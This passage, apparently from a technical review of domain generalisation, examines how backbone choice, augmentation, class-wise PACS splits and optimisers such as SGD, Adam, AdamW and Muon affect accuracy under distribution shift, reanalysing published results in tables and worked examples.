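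Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, came to the same view from the theory. The bound behind feature matching is a relative of the distance bounds that failed to explain the linear trend:

error on the test domain ≤ error on the training domains + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of features apart, and λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on both. Feature matching tries to shrink the divergence. Vedantam and colleagues trained about 12,000 networks with ERM and computed the bound's terms for each. The bound was loose mainly because the divergence was large, and the rank correlation between divergence and error on the test domain was only about 0.15.

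Suppose images are points in a plane, with horses on the left, guitars on the right, photographs at the bottom and sketches at the top. A horizontal line separates the two styles perfectly, so the divergence between them is as large as it can be. But a vertical line fitted to the photographs alone also classifies every sketch correctly.

### Varying the optimiser, augmentation and backbone

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM performed well because of a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. In the conference version, they also suggest that better in-distribution generalisation is a dominant factor behind better out-of-distribution generalisation. They could not test this directly with DomainBed because every algorithm used the same backbone, optimiser and augmentation on all the photographic and artistic datasets.

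Sivaprasad and colleagues did vary them in their October 2021 preprint, which fine-tuned five backbones on PACS. Every backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, and every run lasted 30 epochs. The augmentation consisted of random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and converting about one image in ten to greyscale.

The PACS columns below are averages over the four test styles in their results. The ImageNet column gives rounded accuracies for the standard pretrained versions of these networks.

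| Backbone | ImageNet | Adam, augmented | SGD, not augmented | SGD, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57 | 27.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 70 | 36.3 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74 | 22.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 32.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Inception-ResNet | 80 | 48.4 | 86.5 | 89.0 |

Taken at face value, these results show that the optimiser matters most by far. With Inception-ResNet, SGD scored 89.00% and Adam 48.44%. In a later version of the paper, with six backbones and five runs of each, Sivaprasad and colleagues report 77.69% for Adam and the same 89.00% for SGD. Adam's score rose by 29 points between versions, so the first version's Adam baseline was clearly far from its best.

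The likely cause is the learning rate. To keep the comparison fair, Sivaprasad and colleagues used 0.01 for both SGD and Adam (0.001 for AlexNet, which would not train at higher values). But the same learning rate can produce very different step sizes in the two optimisers. SGD takes small steps when gradients are small, whereas Adam's scaling largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so early in training each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Most weights in a pretrained network are only a few hundredths in size, so steps of 0.01 can soon wipe out much of what the network learned in pretraining. DomainBed's search for ResNet-50 covers learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, which makes 0.01 about 30 times the upper limit of that range.

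DomainBed also provides a direct check, because its ERM baseline on PACS is a ResNet-50 trained with Adam. It scores about 85.5%, whereas the same combination averages 32.4% in the preprint of Sivaprasad and colleagues and about 74% in the later version. Their scores are lower even though they chose models with an oracle and DomainBed chose them using the training domains. DomainBed's score with Adam is also higher than the 80.8% they report for a ResNet-50 with SGD. Their experiment is good evidence that a badly tuned optimiser greatly reduces accuracy under domain shift, but very weak evidence that SGD is better than Adam, since showing that would take a comparison that tunes each separately.

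The SGD runs may not be well tuned either. On photographs, the ResNet-50 trained with SGD and augmentation scored 89.6%, while DomainBed's reached 97.8%. AlexNet also slightly outscored ResNet-18 on photographs, 87.7% to 87.3%, which would be odd if both were near their best, since AlexNet scores about 13 points lower on ImageNet.

### Augmentation helped mostly on sketches

Augmentation raised average accuracy for all five backbones. Inception-ResNet's average rose from 86.53% to 89.00%. Sivaprasad and colleagues write that augmentation almost always improves performance, but their SGD results are much less uniform when broken down by test style.

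| Test style | Mean change from augmentation (points) | Range across backbones | Backbones that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Art painting | +1.1 | −2.1 to +3.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Cartoon | −0.1 | −1.6 to +1.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Sketch | +5.6 | +2.8 to +8.8 | 5 of 5 |

Sketches account for more than four-fifths of the total gain. In DomainBed's repeated runs, ERM's scores on cartoons and sketches have standard errors of about one point, so most of the changes on photographs and cartoons could be noise, but the gain on sketches is too large and consistent to be noise.

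The pattern makes sense because sketches lack colour, and training on distorted colours and some grey images should make a network rely less on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as the removal of features, since the more a team varies some property of the training images, the less the network can use it. If that property is what changes in the new domain, accuracy there should rise. Photographs keep their colours, so the network loses a useful cue without any benefit. The finding is therefore narrower than "augmentation is key to accuracy under domain shift". On these data, a team whose new domain was photographs would have had little reason to use this augmentation.

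### The order of the backbones

Sivaprasad and colleagues say that backbones with higher ImageNet accuracy do better on PACS, and that those with more parameters do not necessarily do so. Among the five backbones trained with SGD and augmentation, the network with higher ImageNet accuracy also has the higher PACS average in nine of the ten pairs. The exception is VGG-19, which has lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 but scores 0.7 to 1.9 points higher on all four PACS styles. That could easily be another effect of the learning rate.

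The gains are also uneven. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 adds about 6 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on PACS. Going from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet adds about 4 on ImageNet and 8.2 on PACS, with a gain of 13.9 on paintings. A better ImageNet network was usually a better starting point for PACS, but the size of the ImageNet gain was a poor predictor of the size of the PACS gain.

ImageNet accuracy is also an odd stand-in for ID accuracy here, because it measures how well the backbone did on its pretraining task, before any training on PACS. A backbone could do well on paintings because pretraining gave it better features for all kinds of pictures, or because its pretraining data included images similar to paintings.

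PACS and VLCS are too small to train modern networks from scratch, so researchers need pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* suggests starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns without human labels, because they leak less information about the test domain. It also recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one.

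### The headline comparison with specialised methods

In their main comparison, Sivaprasad and colleagues compared ERM on Inception-ResNet with the nine algorithms in DomainBed. ERM had the highest accuracy on all four datasets they used. On PACS it reached 88.47%, against 84.0% for DANN, the next best. The DomainBed algorithms used ResNet-50, or a small network for digits, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the algorithm.

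A second mismatch is that the scores Sivaprasad and colleagues give for the other algorithms on PACS and VLCS come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who used leave-one-domain-out cross-validation to obtain them. On PACS, this gave ERM on ResNet-50 83.3%, its lowest score under the three selection rules. With an oracle, ERM scored 87.1%, which is the more relevant figure if Sivaprasad and colleagues also chose their model with an oracle. Their lead over ERM would then fall from 5.2 points to 1.4. On VLCS, their 78.84% is below the 80.2% that C-DANN reached with an oracle, and on Office-Home their 68.95% is level with the 69.0% that Mixup reached with selection on the training domains.

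An appendix to the paper gives a better comparison, with the other algorithms rerun on Inception-ResNet. ERM still comes first on all five datasets tested, but on PACS it scores 89.11% against 89.0% for DANN and 88.9% for IRM and Group DRO. Across the five datasets, it leads DANN by about a point. Nearly all of the headline lead on PACS therefore came from the network, and the choice among the better algorithms made almost no difference. This agrees with DomainBed and extends its conclusion to a stronger backbone.

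The Colored MNIST results in that appendix need explaining, though. ERM averages 74.35% there, compared with 52.0% in DomainBed, or 58.5% with oracle model selection. A classifier that ignored colour completely would score about 75%, so ordinary training would have had to overcome the spurious correlation almost entirely, and nothing else in either paper suggests that it does.

Their results for RSC are also more mixed than their conclusion that it brings no significant improvement. On PACS, RSC lowered the average accuracy of Inception-ResNet from 89.0% to 88.3%, but raised that of ResNet-18 from 79.5% to 84.5% and ResNet-50 from 80.8% to 85.0%. These gains are bigger than those from augmentation. However, RSC may have been making up for poor tuning, since DomainBed's well-tuned ERM reaches 85.7% on ResNet-50 without RSC. On VLCS, RSC changed the averages by less than a point in either direction.

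### ID accuracy on PACS

Sivaprasad and colleagues tested only the OOD part of their claim. They did not plot ID against OOD accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether augmentation, for example, raised Inception-ResNet along a trend line or above it. For ordinary test data, they rely on ImageNet scores and earlier work.

They do give some evidence of how loosely the two accuracies can be connected within a single training run. They held back 5% of the images from the training styles and followed Inception-ResNet through its checkpoints after training had levelled off. On sketches, these late checkpoints scored between 65.0% and 85.1%. The one with the best accuracy on the held-back images scored 83.2%, so ID accuracy was a useful guide. It was a poorer guide on cartoons, where it picked a checkpoint with 83.0% when another had 87.8%. Averaged over the four styles, choosing with an oracle gave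 88.9% and choosing on the training styles gave 86.6%. This 2.3-point difference is nearly as large as the 2.5 points that augmentation added on the same backbone.

Vedantam and colleagues tested whether tuning that lowers ID error also lowers error on the test domain. For each combination of dataset and training domains, they drew 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), keeping the architecture fixed for each dataset. The rank correlation between ID error and error on the test domain was 0.732 on PACS, 0.625 on VLCS and 0.744 on Rotated MNIST.

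Networks with better ID accuracy usually did better on the unseen domain, but the relation was much looser than Miller and colleagues found for the remade CIFAR-10 test sets. This may be partly because DomainBed's search covers mostly sensible settings, so ID accuracy varies less, which would weaken any correlation. But Vedantam and colleagues also stress that accuracy on the test domain varied widely among networks with the same ID accuracy.

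Some of that variation could be predicted from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's answers are, on unlabelled images from the test domain. Across the three datasets, ID error alone had an average rank correlation of 0.712 with error on the test domain. Adding entropy, with a separate fit for each set of domains, raised it to 0.812, which suggests that ID accuracy doesn't fully determine accuracy on the test domain. Entropy on its own did slightly better than ID error overall but worse on PACS.

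Vedantam and colleagues did not vary the backbone, which they considered arguably a second-order effect. The 8-point difference between ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet on PACS makes that hard to accept, even allowing for imperfect tuning. Their study only partly complements the one by Sivaprasad and colleagues, which compares several architectures but reports only OOD accuracy. Vedantam and colleagues report both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, but for a single architecture per dataset.

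### When the classes come from different styles

Sivaprasad and colleagues also found a limit to ordinary training. In one experiment, giraffes were the only class whose training images came from sketches. Training on these sketches reduced the network's accuracy on sketches from 61.67% to 13%, about what guessing among the seven classes would give. The network probably learned to treat the look of a sketch as a sign of a giraffe.

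They turned this idea into a benchmark. The usual PACS test holds back the same style for every class. The class-wise version picks a style at random for each class and holds back only those images. The network might train on horses in every style except cartoons and on guitars in every style except photographs, and then be tested on cartoon horses and photographed guitars. It sees all four styles during training, which ought to make the task easier.

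Class-wise PACS turned out to be harder than the usual test. ERM on Inception-ResNet scored 79.6% on it, against 88% to 89% in the usual test. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, since the test images differ. But four other random splits gave between 78.8% and 79.4%, so the result is not due to one unlucky split.

In the usual test, every training style contains every class, so style alone is little help in predicting the label. In the class-wise test, the training set leaves out some combinations of style and class, such as cartoon horses, so a network can lower its training loss by learning that a cartoon is never a horse. Every test image breaks a rule of this kind. A network that fits the training data more closely may learn this spurious correlation between style and class more strongly.

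Gradient reversal, the specialised method behind DANN, did help here. It gives the network a second output that predicts the style. During training, it flips the sign of that output's gradient before passing it back to the shared layers, which pushes them towards features from which the style is hard to predict. On class-wise PACS this raised ResNet-18 from 71.3% to 74.6%, ResNet-50 from 76.6% to 79.3% and Inception-ResNet from 79.6% to 84.7%. It also added 7 points on VLCS. It made no difference on Office-Home, and Sivaprasad and colleagues saw no significant gain from it in the usual PACS test.

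The largest gain in their table, 5.1 points, is for the strongest backbone, although they write that the benefit shrinks as the backbone improves. Not every specialised method helped. RSC lowered accuracy on all three backbones, and IRM in the DomainBed setup scored 64.8% on class-wise PACS, compared with 79.4% for ERM. Gradient reversal probably worked because it removes the cue that misleads the network in this test.

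A better backbone still helped. With plain ERM, Inception-ResNet beat ResNet-18 by 8.3 points, but this gain did not make up for the way the classes and styles were paired in the training data. Adding a few labelled sketches to the training set may therefore not help the team in the running example. If the only sketches it can find are of giraffes, it may be better off leaving them out.

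## Optimisers: SGD, Adam and Muon compared

Sivaprasad and colleagues used one learning rate for both SGD and Adam on PACS. Several groups have since tuned each optimiser separately. They disagree about which does better under domain shift, partly because the optimisers turn the same gradient into very different steps.

### The update rules

The gradient g lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on the current batch rises as that weight increases. Plain SGD subtracts ηg from the weights θ, where η is the learning rate. Momentum SGD also carries over a share γ of its previous step:

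v ← γv + ηg

θ ← θ − v

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the rule is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√s + ε)

Dividing by √s cancels most of the gradient's size. Researchers call methods that do this "adaptive". RMSProp, an older method, also divides by √s. AdamW is Adam with a separate step for weight decay.

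The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it also controls how adaptive Adam is. If ε is much larger than √s, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves like momentum SGD. Adam can therefore always match momentum SGD if ε can take any value, so comparing the two is only meaningful if ε stays in its usual range.

Muon, a newer optimiser from 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix W. It averages the gradients into a matrix M and splits that into directions and strengths, M = UΣVᵀ (the singular value decomposition). Then it sets every non-zero strength in Σ to 1:

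W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

Suppose a layer's gradient is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix has a strength of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1), so an SGD step moves the layer twice as far along the first direction as along the second. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, which are all positive here, so it moves the layer only along (1, 1). Muon moves it equally far along both.

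### Why equal loss can hide different solutions

A large network can reach nearly zero training loss with many different settings of its weights, and the optimiser affects which of them it finds. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one difference between AdamW and Muon when they converge with weight decay of strength λ. AdamW keeps the size of every individual weight at or below 1/λ, while Muon keeps every singular value of a weight matrix at or below 1/λ. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 1/λ satisfies AdamW's limit, but its largest singular value is 1,000/λ. AdamW can therefore produce a matrix that amplifies inputs in one direction far more than Muon's limit allows. In small language models, Zhang and colleagues found a few outlying singular values after training with AdamW and a more even spread after training with Muon.

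The optimisers also learn patterns in different orders. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses networks without nonlinear steps between their layers. In these networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, then the next strongest, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Researchers call this a simplicity bias. A simplified Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate, so it finishes the weak ones first.

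Adam also seems to have less of this bias than SGD. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks on synthetic data in which one measurement separates the classes fairly well and a second adds information. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent ends up using only the first measurement, while Adam without momentum uses both and makes fewer errors.

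Whether an optimiser's simplicity bias helps on sketches depends on which pattern is strongest in the training pictures. If colour is strongest, an optimiser with this bias may fit the training data without learning much about shape, whereas if shape is strongest, the bias keeps the network from relying on colour.

### Naganuma and colleagues' 20,000 models

The largest comparison, by Naganuma and colleagues, tested three non-adaptive optimisers (plain SGD, momentum SGD and its close variant Nesterov momentum) against two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam) on ten datasets, and repeated two of the tasks with a different network. An automatic search tuned each optimiser's hyperparameters for ID validation accuracy, typically over 200 to 600 runs per optimiser and dataset. The table gives the best OOD score that each family reached in any run, which is oracle selection.

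| Task | Shifted test data | Best non-adaptive | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour link reversed | 40.56 | 89.30 |
| Rotated MNIST | One held-out angle | 95.41 | 96.40 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 photographs | 99.43 | 99.29 |
| PACS | Paintings | 89.55 | 89.30 |
| Office-Home | Art | 65.01 | 63.82 |
| Terra Incognita | One wildlife camera | 63.21 | 62.31 |
| DomainNet | Clip art | 62.24 | 58.48 |
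| Backgrounds Challenge | Swapped backgrounds | 80.09 | 77.90 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.66 | 53.33 |
| CivilComments | Worst demographic group | 60.07 | 46.82 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | Colour link reversed | 33.50 | 31.47 |
| PACS, vision transformer | Paintings | 91.80 | 91.26 |

Non-adaptive optimisers did better than adaptive ones on 10 of the 12 tasks, but by less than 1.5 points on six of those. Their lead exceeded four points only on CivilComments, where the task is to flag toxic comments.

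Each score on the DomainBed datasets is for a single held-out domain. The 89.55% on PACS is for paintings, so it is not comparable with DomainBed's 85.7%, which is an average over all four styles. None of the PACS runs used sketches as the test domain.

Oracle selection favours optimisers with more runs to choose from. Adam had 412 runs on PACS and 699 on Office-Home, compared with 200 on each for momentum SGD, but it still came second on both.

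The adaptive methods' big win on Colored MNIST is less impressive than it looks. The dataset's makers flipped some labels at random, which limits a classifier that relies on shape alone to about 75% in DomainBed's version, or 85% according to Naganuma and colleagues. RMSProp's 89.30% is above both limits, so that network must have used colour in reverse, and it probably did badly on its own training domains. When Naganuma and colleagues selected models by ID accuracy instead, every optimiser scored about 10%. Oddly, in Adam's better runs on this dataset, accuracy on the test domain rose as the network memorised the training set, including the flipped labels.

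### Comparisons at equal ID accuracy

The comparison at equal ID accuracy matters more for the claim that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues say that non-adaptive methods also do better in this comparison, on 11 of 12 tasks. They averaged ten top models per optimiser, selected on the training domains, and their count includes Colored MNIST, where plain SGD won by 10.4% to 10.1%. In the highest of their ten bins of ID accuracy, momentum SGD beat Adam on 9 of 12 tasks, all except the three digit tasks.

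Some of the gaps in that top bin are large. Momentum SGD averaged 78.6% on PACS and Adam 70.9%, although their best scores were only a quarter of a percentage point apart. On CivilComments, momentum SGD averaged 44.8% and Adam 23.6%.

The search may have put Adam at a disadvantage in these averages. It covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 for both optimisers, and Naganuma and colleagues describe the starting distribution as uniform. If that means uniform on a linear scale, only about 3% of the initial draws fell below 0.0003, the top of DomainBed's range for fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with Adam. The search then moved towards better values, but many Adam runs probably used learning rates that were too high. That would lower Adam's average more than its best score, which is the pattern on PACS.

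The bins are also wide, and the top one on PACS runs from 90% to 100% ID accuracy. A smaller experiment with tuned settings avoids this problem because momentum SGD and Adam had almost the same ID accuracy (96.79% and 96.78%). Adam was still about three points less accurate on paintings, at 83.9% compared with 87.0%. However, in a separate test with three random seeds, Adam's accuracy on paintings ranged from 81.2% to 87.1%, while momentum SGD's stayed between 86.5% and 87.7%. These results are better evidence that Adam is more variable than that it is worse by a fixed amount.

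On the Amazon reviews, the gap between momentum SGD and Adam depended on the learning-rate schedule. With the default schedule, linear decay, momentum SGD scored 54.67% and Adam 52.00%. With cosine decay, both scored 54.67%. These scores move in steps of 1.33 points, which is what one review in 75 would produce, so the gap under linear decay amounts to two reviews.

The CivilComments gap persisted under every learning-rate schedule that Naganuma and colleagues tried, though it shrank from 10.9 points to 3.5 when the rate was constant. But other studies contradict it. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on CivilComments and on three other datasets where some groups break a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues' ERM baseline, trained with AdamW, scored 56.0% on the worst group, nine points above the best of the 554 Adam runs. Those runs were therefore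 probably a poor sample of what Adam can do on this task.

### When AdamW beats SGD

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets with distribution shifts, tried six learning rates for each optimiser, and chose the rate with the highest ID validation accuracy. The table gives averages over the five datasets. CLIP models learned from images paired with captions, DINO learned from unlabelled images, and ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network.

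| Network | ID, SGD | ID, AdamW | OOD, SGD | OOD, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 66.8 | 82.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 90.6 | 91.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.6 | 92.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

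AdamW's average lead was 1.2 points on ID data and 4.0 points on OOD data. Nearly all of this lead came from the newer networks, and the two optimisers were level on the ResNets.

Kumar and colleagues traced the difference to the first layer. In the newer networks, its gradients are much larger than those of other layers at the start of fine-tuning. SGD uses one learning rate for all layers, so it changes the first layer too much or the others too little. AdamW's scaling avoids this. When the researchers froze the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, SGD's average OOD accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.7%, slightly above AdamW's 76.0%. Freezing it barely helped AdamW (76.5%), as one would expect if AdamW's advantage came from making smaller changes to that layer.

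The large first-layer gradients seem to come from pretraining with AdamW. Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet with each optimiser, and only the AdamW-pretrained network had these gradients. Fine-tuning that network with SGD gave worse OOD accuracy, while the SGD-pretrained network did well with SGD. A team choosing an optimiser for fine-tuning should therefore find out which optimiser was used to pretrain the backbone.

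This mismatch could explain why SGD did well on the ResNets that Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned, since the standard ResNet-50 is pretrained with SGD. It cannot explain their CivilComments result, where SGD did better on a language model pretrained with an Adam-type optimiser.

Kumar and colleagues also report pairs of models with nearly the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. On Living-17, which tests new subtypes of familiar animals, ConvNeXt scored 98.7% ID with SGD and 98.6% with AdamW, but 94.0% OOD with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, ConvNeXt scored 99.0% ID with SGD and 99.5% with AdamW, but 80.2% OOD with SGD and 89.8% with AdamW. Which optimiser does better OOD depends on the shift, and ID accuracy is almost no help in predicting it. Kumar and colleagues noticed that SGD tends to do better when the fine-tuning data resembles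 the pretraining data, as on Living-17, whose pictures come from ImageNet.

### Why the trend line did not reveal this

When Miller and colleagues varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of ResNets, the models stayed on one line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under shift. The sweeps did not compare SGD with Adam, and such wide sweeps can hide small differences. Still, changing the optimiser seems unlikely to move the models off the line when even a learning rate of 10 did not.

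One likely reason is that Miller and colleagues trained those networks from scratch, so the networks learned everything from the ID data. A pretrained network already has features that may suit the new domain, and the optimiser affects how many of them remain after fine-tuning. ID accuracy is a poor measure of this loss because the network can replace a general feature with a narrower one that works just as well on the training domains.

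Pretraining is only part of the explanation. Naganuma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch and tested it on the Backgrounds Challenge, whose images show objects pasted onto the wrong backgrounds. The best ID accuracy was the same for both optimisers, but momentum SGD's best OOD score was 2.2 points higher. This test breaks the spurious correlation between object and background, so the order in which an optimiser learns features should matter more there than on a remake of the original test set.

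Naganuma and colleagues ran the experiment most like Miller and colleagues'. They trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested it on artificially corrupted images. Accuracy averaged 42.9% for momentum SGD and 42.1% for Adam, with standard deviations of nearly 7 points across runs. These results show no sign of an optimiser effect, as the trend line would predict.

### Increasing, linear and diminishing returns

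Naganuma and colleagues also plotted OOD against ID accuracy for all their models and found three patterns. On PACS and most of the other DomainBed datasets, OOD accuracy rises slowly at first and then steeply as ID accuracy nears its maximum, which they call increasing returns. On DomainNet, the relation is roughly a straight line (linear returns). On CivilComments, the curve flattens, so further ID gains improve accuracy on the worst group only a little (diminishing returns).

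A plot of OOD against ID accuracy can get steeper on ordinary axes and still be consistent with accuracy on the line. On the invented probit line from earlier, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, ID accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 63%, 78%, 87% and 97%. Each extra point of ID accuracy goes with about 1.5 extra points of OOD accuracy between 80% and 90% ID accuracy, and about 2.3 between 95% and 99%. Naganuma and colleagues therefore repeated the plots on the probit scale, and several were still not straight.

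Diminishing returns are harder to reconcile with a straight line. They may arise partly because average ID accuracy depends mostly on the common kinds of comment, so a model can keep improving on those without learning anything about the group where it is least accurate. Tuning for the last point of ID accuracy is worthwhile for a team that sees the PACS pattern, but on a task like CivilComments, measuring accuracy separately for each group would be more useful.

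### Flat minima

Some optimisers look for weights that still give a low loss after a small change in any direction. Researchers call such regions flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by minimising the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ]

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights, so every step needs two gradient computations instead of one. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from many points late in training, and this average tends to lie nearer the middle of a flat region. SWAD, a version for domain generalisation, averages at every step and uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop. Flatness-aware minimisation also penalises the steepest slope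 near the current weights.

The argument for using these methods under domain shift is that a new domain changes the loss surface and moves its minimum. If the old minimum was flat, the loss at the old weights should still be low. But this works only if the change resembles a small movement of the weights, and a switch from photographs to sketches may not.

In Naganuma and colleagues' small test on PACS, SAM had the highest ID accuracy, 97.5% against 96.8% for both momentum SGD and Adam. On paintings it scored 86.7%, 2.7 points above Adam but 0.4 below momentum SGD. On the Amazon reviews it beat momentum SGD by 0.9 points ID and 0.7 OOD. The baseline matters a lot here, because a team that switched from Adam to SAM would see a clear OOD gain on PACS but could get as large a gain from momentum SGD with half the computation per step.

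Even when such methods do help, it is doubtful that sharpness is the cause. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies some of the curvatures of the loss by 100. Two networks that make the same predictions on every sketch can therefore have very different sharpness, at least by the simplest measures.

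Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, 2026) compared models trained with the same optimiser on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.69 between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance. That leaves more than half of the variation in the gap unexplained, and the test data was in-distribution. They also found that Muon trains stably at a sharpness above the limit for Adam-type methods. Raw sharpness values are therefore not comparable across optimisers, so it would be risky to use them to choose between Adam and Muon.

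### Muon on corrupted images and text

Muon became popular because it trains language models faster than Adam. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, asked whether it also learns better features. They trained two image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), and tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five strengths. They also trained two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and tested them on text with artificial typing errors. They left SGD out of the GPT-2 experiments because it does not train such language models well. They tuned each optimiser's learning rate on clean data. In the image experiments, "Adam" means AdamW.

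| Model | Measure on corrupted data | Muon | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy (higher is better) | 32.17 | 28.49 | 31.85 |
| ViT-S | Accuracy (higher is better) | 55.84 | 54.12 | 49.22 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 37.89 | 39.70 | – |
| GPT-2, 354 million weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 31.92 | 33.64 | – |

Muon had the best average in all four cases, though on ResNet-18 it led SGD by only 0.3 points and was slightly behind on blur and digital distortions.

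These experiments are good evidence that Muon's benefit carries over to corrupted inputs. However, Ruan and colleagues give no clean accuracies alongside the results, so we can't tell whether Muon lies above the trend line, meaning that it improves corrupted accuracy by more than its clean accuracy would predict. Suppose clean and corrupted accuracy follow a probit line with a slope of 1, and ViT-S trained with Adam has a clean accuracy of about 80%. Muon would then need a clean accuracy of only about 81.2% to explain its entire lead of 1.7 points on corrupted images, and a better optimiser could easily add that much. For ResNet-18, a clean gain of 0.3 points over SGD would be enough.

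Corruptions also differ from domain shifts. A blurred photograph of a horse is still a photograph, whereas a domain shift can replace photographs with drawings. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions barely predicts robustness to natural shifts.

Ruan and colleagues also measured each network's margin, which is the score for the correct answer minus the highest score for a wrong one. The larger the margin, the more the scores must be disturbed to change the answer. In the final layer of ViT-S, the average margins were 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD, the same order as the accuracies. However, doubling all of a network's scores doubles its margins without changing any answer, so a 5% difference between Muon and Adam is weak evidence by itself.

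Their other measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions a layer's features use. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. Adam has the lowest effective rank but is nearly five points more accurate than SGD on the corrupted images, so more varied features cannot be the main reason for the difference in accuracy between those two.

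### The theorem at matched loss

Ruan and colleagues support these measurements with a theorem. It assumes m groups of n classes each, as breeds of dog might form one group and kinds of car another. Each class's input has a part of strength a shared with its group and a part of strength b unique to the class, with a no larger than b. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains with very small steps and no momentum. Ruan and colleagues compare the optimisers when each first reaches the same loss. For large m and n, Muon's average margin and effective rank are always higher than Adam's, and they are higher than gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small.

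The proof compares how strongly the classifier separates groups with how strongly it separates classes within a group. The ratio of the two is

Muon: √(a²n + b²) / b

Adam: 1 + an/b

If a = b and each group has 100 classes, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam reaches the target loss mostly by separating dogs from cars, so it needs less separation between breeds. Its margin is therefore smaller, because the closest wrong answer is another breed.

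The theorem directly supports the idea that different solutions can have the same loss. However, it does not include a test domain, and it assumes that both parts of the input are reliable. When one part is misleading, learning both evenly can be a disadvantage.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested that case with handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, whose position revealed the label, and tested on digits without the pixel. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the shape of the digit first and the pixel later. As they made the pixel brighter, it became the dominant pattern and Muon overtook SGD.

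Their second experiment resembles class-wise PACS, because the training data leaves out some combinations. A small linear network had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 pairs during training. With SGD, it also translated the other 35 correctly. With the simplified Muon, it reached the same near-perfect training loss but failed on the other 35, because it had learned each pair separately. These are toy problems, and they show only that Muon's advantage on corrupted inputs may not extend to every shift.

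Results on adversarial examples are also mixed. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon consistently beat AdamW and roughly matched SGD on CIFAR-10, but that SGD was better on ImageNet with the tuning available.

### Models between AdamW and Muon

If the two optimisers find different solutions, combining those solutions might work better than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2-style models of 30 to 50 million weights. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually fails because equivalent neurons sit in different positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore reordered and rotated the parts of one network to match the other. They then connected the two sets of weights with a path of two straight segments and trained the point where the segments meet.

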